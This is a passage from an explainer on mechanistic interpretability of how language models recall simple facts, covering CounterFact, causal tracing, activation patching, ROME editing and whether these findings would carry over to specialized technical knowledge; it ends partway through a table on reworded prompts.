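# Do interpretability findings from simple factual datasets transfer to specialized technical knowledge?

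## What is being compared, and how do researchers look inside a model?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a neural network computes its answers by examining and altering the numbers inside it. They have a fairly detailed account of how large language models store and retrieve facts, but most of it is based on simple facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Doctors, chemists, programmers and lawyers also rely on specialized technical knowledge, meaning classifications, rules, procedures and judgments that depend on context. Whether the account also applies to this kind of knowledge matters for safety, because some developers want to remove dangerous technical knowledge from a model or check whether it has any, and many of the available methods were developed using simple facts.

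A person might ask a model to name the capital of France, or to give the most likely diagnosis for a patient. The patient might be a 29-year-old woman who has had joint pain and tiredness for two months, with a rash across her cheeks that worsens in sunlight. Her tests show a low platelet count and protein in her urine.

The question about the capital has a single one-word answer, "Paris", which is right regardless of the surrounding text. The most likely diagnosis is systemic lupus erythematosus, but "lupus" or "SLE" would also do, and a careful doctor would add a few alternatives and ask for an antibody test. The diagnosis also depends on the rest of the woman's history. If she had been taking hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug that can cause a lupus-like illness, the doctor would have to reconsider. "Erythematosus" is also a much rarer word than "Paris". The capital needs only one association,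 but joint pain fits dozens of diseases, so the diagnosis has to come from several findings taken together.

These differences do not always occur together. For example, the brand name of a drug is a medical fact with a one-word answer, and the mother of a minor celebrity is a simple fact about a rare name. If a finding from facts about capitals does not hold for case histories, the cause could be length, rarity, context or the need for several steps, and researchers cannot tell which if their study changes all of them at once.

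### The simple datasets

Four collections of simple facts recur in this research. The oldest is zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) attached crowd-written questions to each relation in order to extract facts from Wikipedia text. *Weakly-Supervised Questions for Zero-Shot Relation Extraction* (2023) describes ten ways of dividing the dataset, each with 120 relation types and about 858,000 sentences, half of which contain no answer. Researchers who edit facts inside models later used the questions to test stored knowledge, usually in much smaller samples. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 records, each with a fact, a rewording of it and an unrelated fact.

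Meng and colleagues found that zsRE could not distinguish a superficial change of wording from a real change to a fact, so they built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects but only 749 different objects. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model initially assigns the replacement a low probability, so a successful edit has to change the model's predictions substantially. Each record also has two rewordings and ten "neighborhood" prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. These prompts test whether an edit leaves related facts unchanged. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower outside Paris should still place the Louvre in Paris.

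Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) assembled a broader set of 47 relations and about 11,000 examples for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Twenty-six of the relations are factual. The others cover common sense (the color of a fruit), language (the past tense of a verb) and social bias (the gender that people associate with a job). The set has only 24 examples about capital cities, the field's usual illustration, compared with 994 about the mothers of famous people. All but six of the factual relations come from CounterFact, so agreement between studies of the two datasets is weaker confirmation than it would be if the datasets were independent.

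The last collection describes invented people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated 100,000 of them, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A script states these attributes in a six-sentence biography, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. Inventing the people lets researchers control what a model is taught about them, whereas a model trained on internet text may answer a question about Abraham Lincoln because that exact question was in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on everyone's biography and on questions about half of the people, then tested them on questions about the other half. They later scaled the design to 20 million people. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) uses a version with 2,000 people that includes street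 addresses and housemates.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives another reason for the format. In its version, no fact follows from any other, so a correct answer must come from recall rather than reasoning. This is a sensible way to isolate recall, but it leaves out much of what distinguishes technical knowledge, since a diagnosis is supposed to follow from the clinical findings.

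Researchers use short prompts and one-token answers for similar practical reasons. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model reads and predicts, and at each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. When the answer is one token, a researcher can run the model once and read one score at a known position. A 200-token diagnosis involves 200 predictions, each dependent on the ones before it, and it is far from clear which to measure.

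Short prompts can also be written in matched pairs. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" differ only in their subject, so any difference inside the model must come from the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, needed both prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens, and they assembled 145 such pairs from the data of Meng and colleagues. It would be much harder to find two case histories that have the same number of tokens and differ only in one medically meaningful respect.

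Researchers usually keep only the facts that a model already completes correctly, because otherwise there is no successful retrieval to study. This can shrink a dataset by more than half. GPT-J, the main model in the work of Hernandez and colleagues, got 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples right. The findings therefore describe facts that a model retrieves well, in a form that suits the measurement. For instance, a first-token score cannot separate two universities whose names both begin "University of". Meng and colleagues stated that they had not investigated logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

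### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey the parts that researchers examine. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to the stream:

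new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

The final state of the stream is a sum that includes each component's addition, so a researcher can estimate how much each one contributed to the score for "Paris".

Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. One part of a head determines which positions to copy from, and another determines what to copy. In "The Space Needle is in", the model predicts the next token at the word "in", and only attention can bring information about the Space Needle to that position.

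MLP layers transform each token position separately. Zhang and colleagues describe the common view that these layers act as a kind of memory, in which a layer detects a pattern in the stream and adds associated content. On this view, a layer could detect a pattern that stands for the Space Needle and add something that stands for Seattle. Results from causal tracing, a form of activation patching, indicated that MLP layers in the middle of the stack play a leading role in recalling simple facts.

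### Activation patching

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. The usual procedure has three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, say the output of one MLP layer at one token, with the saved value from the clean run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the patched run for every layer and position of interest.

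To compare components, researchers put the result on a common scale:

patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The formula often uses a logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. The formula gives (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75, so the patch has recovered three quarters of the gap. A result of 0 means the patch recovered none of the gap, and 1 means it recovered all of it. The result is negative if the patch pushes the output further toward "Rome" than in the corrupted run.

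Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a patch can also raise the logit difference just by lowering the wrong answer's logit, so they advise checking the two logits separately. The choice of corruption also matters. Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, can identify different components than swapping in another subject.

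The direction of the patch also changes what it can show. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that is active only when both A and B are. Restoring A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information lay elsewhere. In this example, that inference would be wrong if only A or only B had been restored.

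In the case history, if a model reaches "lupus" only when the rash and the urine test occur together, patching one finding at a time could miss both. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, quantified this problem for the space of all mechanisms expressible as a cubic polynomial in the components' outputs, with idealized straight-line connections between the components. Patching one component at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that space when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. The problem was less severe in real models. In 185 runs on three models, single patches never completely missed the interactions tested, though in 171 of the runs the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible when both components changed at once. In one well-studied circuit, which works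 out who receives an object in a sentence, changing an earlier attention head altered a later head's effect by a median of only 2.62%. So single patches may be good enough for many simple tasks, but there is less reason to assume so for a task that requires combining evidence.

Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts tested, and that it traces only what differs between the two prompts being compared. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" finds components that select which attribute to recall. Neither swap would reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts. When researchers patch a case history, the components they identify as important will therefore depend on which contrast they choose.

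### Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and the word "decodable"

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations while leaving the model unchanged. To build one for the lupus example, a researcher would run thousands of case histories through the model, save the residual stream at some layer, label each case as autoimmune or not, and fit the classifier. If the classifier does well on new cases, the property is decodable at that layer.

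Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) require no labels in advance. The usual reason for using them, which Zhang and colleagues give, is that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, typically with 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers. It is trained to reconstruct the original activation accurately while keeping total feature activity low. A person then reads the texts that activate a feature and names it, for example "food". The reconstruction is never perfect, and the lost information may matter to the model's behavior.

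Both tools show what information can be decoded from a model, but not whether the model uses it. Hernandez and colleagues primed GPT-J with a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", stated twice, and then had it complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time, but a linear readout of its activations at the subject ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes.

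### Four meanings of "transfer"

The statement that findings "transfer" from capitals to diagnoses could mean any of four things.

Transfer could mean that the same tools give readable results. A probe might identify the disease category, or SAE features might correspond to clinical concepts. That would be useful, but it would not show how the model arrives at a diagnosis.

Transfer could mean that the same layers and token positions matter for both kinds of knowledge. Token positions are hard to compare, because studies of simple facts focus on the last token of the subject, and a case history may have no single subject.

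Transfer could mean that the model retrieves both kinds of knowledge through the same steps. For example, it might gather facts about a subject at the subject's position in the prompt, then copy the relevant one to the end of the prompt. Two tasks could depend on the same layers even if those layers perform different steps in each task.

Transfer could also mean that edits and removals work as well on technical knowledge as on simple facts. An edit to a simple fact succeeds if it holds when the prompt is reworded and doesn't change neighboring facts. An edit to a rule or procedure would also have to change the model's answers in cases that follow from it.

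Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. A probe can read information that the model never uses, and an edit could succeed in a layer that patching did not identify. A developer who wants to delete hazardous knowledge needs edits and removals to transfer, but could do without a full account of the retrieval steps. An auditor who only inspects the model needs readable results and some assurance that what the tools read is relevant to what the model can do.

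## How do models recall simple facts?

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model can predict "Seattle". In 2022 and 2023, several research groups worked out much of how this happens, mostly in models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which are small by today's standards. MLP layers add facts about the Space Needle at the last token of its name, and attention heads later bring the relevant one to the end of the prompt. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) still describes this as the view on which mechanistic studies converge. The earlier groups agreed less on how the model selects the relevant fact and on whether attention heads also store facts.

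### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the internal states on which a fact depends. In this form of activation patching, the model GPT-2 XL reads the same Space Needle prompt in all three runs. Noise on the subject's tokens corrupts the second run, and in the third, the restored run, the researchers keep the noise but set one internal state back to its clean value. They then compare the probability of "Seattle" across the runs:

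total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the probability is 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% in the restored run. The noise lowered the probability by 50 percentage points, and restoring that one state recovered 25 of them.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Near the subject, the most effective single state to restore was the residual stream at layer 15 of 48, at the subject's last token, which recovered an average of 8.7 points. States just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, because the answer has to appear there. The peak at the subject was the new finding. The model processes "Needle" before "is in downtown", so any information about Seattle in that state cannot depend on those later words.

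Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

A further test gives better evidence about what the MLP layers do. The researchers restored a state at the last subject token but fixed the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values, so the MLP layers could not respond to the restored state. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. The low-layer states therefore seem to matter because the MLP layers above them process the subject further, and this processing seems to be complete by the higher layers.

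From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a subject and output stored properties of it. In their account, these properties add up in the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token. The researchers also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

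Causal tracing changes activations, which exist only while the model runs, but a stored fact must be in the weights. To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits the weights of one MLP layer to change one fact.

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming state into a pattern of neuron activity. The second, W, turns that pattern into the layer's output. ROME treats the pattern as a key *k* and the output as a value *v* = W*k*, so that W works as a key-value store. For example, the key might represent the Space Needle, and the value the fact that it is in Seattle.

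To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor needs a new pair, *k*\* and *v*\*. The key is the average activity at the last subject token over a set of texts that end in "Space Needle" and have random beginnings, which makes it less dependent on whatever came before the name. The value comes from a search for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" while changing its completions of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. The editor then replaces W with

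Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − W*k*\*) / ((C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Here C summarizes which keys commonly occur, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by *k*\* gives W*k*\* + (*v*\* − W*k*\*), which is *v*\*, so the new fact is in place. For any other key *k*, the layer's output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*, so it hardly changes if that number is close to zero. Of all the changes that would send *k*\* to *v*\*, this one gives the smallest squared error on the existing pairs. The update is called "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

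Meng and colleagues used CounterFact to compare ROME with other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) and a constrained version that limits how much each weight can change. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the model gave the desired object a higher probability than the competing object, even if neither was its top prediction.

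| Method | New fact, original wording | New fact, reworded | Neighboring subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but disrupted its recall of neighboring facts. Constrained fine-tuning preserved most neighboring facts but often failed when the wording changed. ROME did well on all three measures, and did so again on GPT-J. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, a mistake it also made before the edit. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best to new wordings around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the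 strongest effect.

Each edit works in only one direction. Changing the city of the Space Needle does not change the landmark that the model names for Seattle, which requires a separate edit. ROME also edits only one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT scaled the approach to 10,000 facts, as Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) note in *Summing Up The Facts*. They also mention Thibodeau's (2022) objection that ROME may simply add a "loud" new fact. If it does, the old fact could still be in the weights, which would make ROME a weaker test of where facts are than the table suggests, and a poor template for deleting facts.

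### Three steps from subject to answer

Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing one layer can change a fact that tracing locates in another. This discrepancy led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how a model uses a fact during recall. For each model, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

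Their main tool was attention knockout, which stops the last position in the prompt from attending to chosen earlier positions over several neighboring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is in downtown", in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So the last position receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

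To find out what the subject's position holds by then, Geva and colleagues treated the residual stream at the last subject token as though it were the model's final state and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, the share was 4.1% for the average of the subject's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them. Switching off ten consecutive MLP layers early in the model lowered the share by about 88% on average, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%. Reading intermediate states this way is approximate, especially in early layers, but the difference between MLP layers and attention is large and comes from an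 intervention.

These results suggest that models recall a fact in three steps. First, early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to its representation. Next, information about the relation moves to the last position. Attention then extracts the attribute that matches the relation.

To test the last step, Geva and colleagues looked at what each layer's attention and MLP outputs add at the last position. They counted an extraction whenever the token an output favored most was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention outputs extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, and MLP outputs did so for 31.3%. Both kinds of extraction can occur on the same prompt. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject, the rate for attention outputs fell to 30.2%.

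Attention also did more than pass on whatever was most prominent at the subject. At extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens promoted by the subject's state, and the attention output moved it to first.

### Adding up partial answers

For nearly a third of the prompts, no attention layer ranked the answer first by itself. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that several components each raise the answer's score slightly, and only their combined effect is enough to rank it first. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in Pythia-2.8B. For each attention head, they calculated how much it added directly to the score for "Italy" and divided that amount among the tokens the head had read from.

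Some attention heads read almost entirely from the subject. They raised the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, regardless of the question. Others read almost entirely from the relation and raised the scores of many countries, regardless of the subject. A third group did both. MLP layers at the last position also raised the scores of many countries at once, without raising the correct one more than the others.

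Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores for "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to the scores for "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 4 and the others have 2, even though each group of heads raised another word's score by the same amount.

The additive account differs from that of Geva and colleagues, in which the last position uses the relation to select the right attribute. The best evidence for the additive account is that subject heads promote attributes that don't fit the relation. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raised "basketball". Replacing the activations of the main relation heads did not reduce performance on average, as expected if those heads carry nothing specific to the subject. However, the dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was in the model's top ten. Early results also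 suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, so selection may play a greater part there.

### When the last step is a linear map

Once the model has enriched the subject, getting from there to the answer can be surprisingly simple. Hernandez and colleagues tried to replace that whole stretch of computation with one formula per relation:

final state ≈ βW*s* + *b*

Here *s* is the state at the last subject token in a middle layer, *b* is a constant vector, β is a scaling factor and W is a matrix computed from the model. Each entry in W measures how much one number in the final state changes when one number in *s* changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. If the formula works for "plays the instrument", the same W and *b* should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Carol Jantsch to "tuba".

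For 48% of the 47 relations, the formula gave the same first token as the full model for a majority of subjects. The formula did much worse on the subject's initial token vector than on a middle-layer state, so the match depends on enrichment. The researchers also ran the formula backwards to calculate how Miles Davis's state would have to change for the model to answer "guitar", and then made that change. Such changes tended to work for the relations on which the formula matched the model (correlation 0.84), so for those relations the formula captures something that affects the model's output.

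Linear methods worked poorly for some other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggested that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer.

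Rohweder and colleagues found the same spread in a recent model, OLMo-3-7B, where the formula matched the model for 87.5% of capital cities and 7.5% of people's fathers. They argue that the difference depends less on the relation than on what is prominent in the model's representation of the subject. For example, a country's representation readily yields its capital, but few people are known for who their father is. To measure prominence, they built a readout from the prompt "{} is known for", using no information about any particular relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the linear formula's success.

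The match rates should be treated with some caution because they count only the first token. For 54 of 91 people, the first token of the model's answer about their university was "University". Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and scaling factor for each relation using the same subjects they scored, which tends to inflate the results.

Rohweder and colleagues cite a finding by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that the linear formula works better when the subject and object often appear together in training text. Specialist terms are rare, so the formula might fit them less well, though this is an extrapolation from the names and places in the usual datasets.

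### What the athletes did not reveal

None of these studies explains how the MLP layers look up a fact. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, tried to explain this neuron by neuron in Pythia-2.8B. The team chose a narrow task, naming whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Names suit this purpose because many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the first name and surname before it can look up the sport.

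The team reduced the process to three stages. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname's position. The next five MLP layers turn the combined name into a state from which the sport can be read. Later attention heads, one far more important than the rest, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team replaced that head and everything after it with a linear readout built from the head's weights, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%.

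They also removed the text before the name, along with all attention after the first two layers. With enough MLP layers left in place, accuracy still reached 94%. The model evidently retrieves the sport whenever it processes the name, even without a question about sport. This can work for a famous athlete, but not for a patient in a case history, because the model has no stored facts about that patient.

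The Google DeepMind team then tried to explain the five MLP layers. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons act as AND gates. For example, a neuron might activate only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and then add everything the model has stored about Michael Jordan. The team tested this hypothesis in three ways, and it failed each time.

Cutting the connections between the MLP layers significantly reduced performance, which suggests that such neurons don't work independently. The effects of disabling individual neurons were also nearly unrelated across nine facts about Jordan, though they should have been similar if the same neurons supplied every fact about him. The only moderate correlation was between the effects on the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, possibly just because both are years.

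For the third test, the team measured how far a neuron's response to the full name exceeds what the two halves would produce separately:

excess = response(Michael Jordan) − response(Michael, other surname) − response(other first name, Jordan) + response(neither)

The excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for an AND gate and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for a neuron that just adds up the halves. Among the neurons that feed the main attention head, a median of only about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers had done part of the combining.

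The second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later layers look up the code. The MLP layers did remove much of the resemblance between names that share a part. But if the early layers only scrambled names, a probe should not have been able to read the sport from those layers' output, and the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A mixture of scrambling and lookup would fit the results, but the team found that version extremely hard to falsify.

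They did find one neuron that responded more to baseball players than to the other athletes, with an AUC of 0.89. Holding this neuron at its average activity made the model worse at predicting the sport of baseball players. On other text, the neuron also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", so it was not specific to baseball.

The team concluded that they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal. The facts themselves may be part of the difficulty. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help the model work out what George Brett plays, so it has to memorize each case, and its weights may contain no general rule to find. Technical knowledge could be easier to interpret in that respect, since much of it follows rules, provided that the model has learned the rules and not just many individual cases.

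### Memorized but not retrievable

All of this work starts from facts that a model can already retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li asked what makes a fact retrievable. They tried training a model on biographies and questions together. They also tried the more usual order, training a model on the biographies alone, then fine-tuning it on questions about half of the people and testing it on questions about the other half.

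When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model memorized the text but answered almost none of the questions correctly. Neither a larger model nor longer training helped. For example, one of the invented people, Anya Briar Forger, worked in Menlo Park. A model trained this way could complete the sentence about her workplace when it came at the end of her biography, but fail to answer "Where did Anya Briar Forger work?"

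Accuracy improved greatly when the training data contained several differently worded biographies of each person, or the same sentences in a different order. Probes showed that training on varied text made a person's attributes almost linearly readable from the model's activations at the tokens of the name. When each person had only one biography, the model learned which words follow which without attaching the facts to the person, and the information was spread over the other words of the biography.

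Allen-Zhu and Li found other ways to make facts retrievable. When they mixed the questions into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people for whom it had seen only one biography. Training on varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, also improved its answers about everyone else.

A model therefore learns enrichment at the subject from the right kind of text, and it may not happen for every fact. The Space Needle has been described in many different wordings, but a specialized laboratory procedure might appear in only a few documents, in nearly the same words each time. A model might then be able to continue the original document but not answer a question about it, and an auditor who only asked questions would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. It is uncertain how often this happens in practice, because Allen-Zhu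 and Li used small models trained only on biographies and questions about them, and the celebrity result suggests that practice on well-covered topics can carry over to poorly covered ones.

### Do attention heads also store facts?

In these accounts, MLP layers add most of the factual information at the subject, and attention moves most of it to the end of the prompt. The accounts differ on which MLP layers matter. Causal tracing pointed to the middle layers, while Geva and colleagues and the athlete study pointed to earlier ones. These findings may be compatible, because restoring a state can recover the answer only once that state contains enough information about the subject. The tracing effect could therefore peak after several earlier layers have each added a little.

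The harder disagreement is about attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers store the facts and attention only copies them. Geva and colleagues challenged this by examining the weights of the attention heads, from which they estimated the output tokens each head would promote for any input token. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the right answer was among a head's top ten output tokens for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, and some heads held hundreds of them.

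This is good evidence that attention weights contain associations between subjects and answers, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them. The calculation uses a token's initial vector, whereas in a real run the head reads an enriched state that may already contain the answer. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers subject states from early in the model, before enrichment was complete, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. The heads evidently depend a good deal on what the MLP layers add.

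The athlete study fits the copying view better. The sport was mostly readable at the athlete's name by layer 6, and the main extracting head is in layer 16. That head only has to detect the direction in the residual stream that represents basketball and pass it on, so it doesn't have to store which athlete plays which sport. The linear formulas of Hernandez and colleagues also fit this view, since they use one matrix for every subject in a relation. But both results come from cases where a linear readout works, so they don't show how models recall facts such as the names of chief executives, for which nobody found one.

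Editing experiments also give some support to the view that MLP layers store facts. When Meng and colleagues edited attention weights in late layers instead of an MLP layer, the model tended to repeat the new answer without learning it as a fact. But Nichani and colleagues (2025), whose work Rohweder and colleagues summarize, show theoretically that a one-layer transformer can divide its storage of facts between attention and MLP weights in different proportions, so the basic design does not force facts into the MLP layers.

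For the simple facts in these studies, MLP layers probably store most of the associations, and some attention heads store others. Trying to delete a fact by editing only the MLP layers could therefore leave a usable trace of it in the attention weights.

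## Does the account survive a change of wording, task or model?

The account of recall so far comes mostly from one kind of test, in which a model completes a short sentence about a famous person or place. If the account fails when researchers reword the sentence, ask for the same fact in another format or switch to another model, there is little reason to expect it to hold for diagnoses or legal rules. Several studies have made these changes while keeping to simple facts. The broad outline holds up fairly well, but claims about which layer stores a fact or which attention heads determine an answer often do not.

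### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose a layer for ROME and treated the success of their edits as confirmation that tracing had found the right place. They compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing and editing also agree for individual facts.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP layers five at a time and recorded what fraction of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, trying nine of the model's 28 layers in turn, and scored each edit:

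rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

Here P is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises P from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

Edits did not work best where the tracing effect was strongest, although that would be expected if the best place to edit a fact were the place where the model stores it. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%.

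Hase and colleagues got similar results with ROME and three other editing methods, and with different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The other methods and goals matter because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, so tracing had more to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when the goal closely imitated tracing itself, by making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The result for erasure matters most for safety, because a developer who wants to remove knowledge might reasonably begin by locating it.

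Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to store it. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where a model's activations carry a fact, but not where changing the weights would alter the answer.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting edits, includes an example that fits this explanation. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", the first word of "South Africa" becomes the leading candidate at layer 42 of 48. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" became the leading candidate at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged about as late as the old one. This is a single example, but it supports Thibodeau's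 objection that a ROME edit may leave the old fact in place.

Meng and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their project page presents editing as a check on what tracing found and does not discuss the discrepancy. Hase and colleagues do, however, thank two members of the Meng group for discussing the methods and conclusions. Hase and colleagues reject only the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit. They accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of MLP layers at the last subject token, and that ROME works best on average at that token.

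*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) suggests that a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited component originally held the knowledge. Wang and Veitch developed a way to find the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a chosen location. In one of their examples, edits at random locations changed the model's behavior as effectively as aligning the full model.

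*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, and the results were mixed. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified. Both figures compare whole layers, so even the LLaDA result doesn't show that tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact.

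### Rewording the prompt

Benz and colleagues also traced each fact in GPT-2 XL using differently worded prompts. The layer with the strongest effect changed every time they reworded the Eiffel Tower prompt, and it changed for one rewording of the Space Needle prompt.

| Prompt | Traced layer (of 48) |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
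| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

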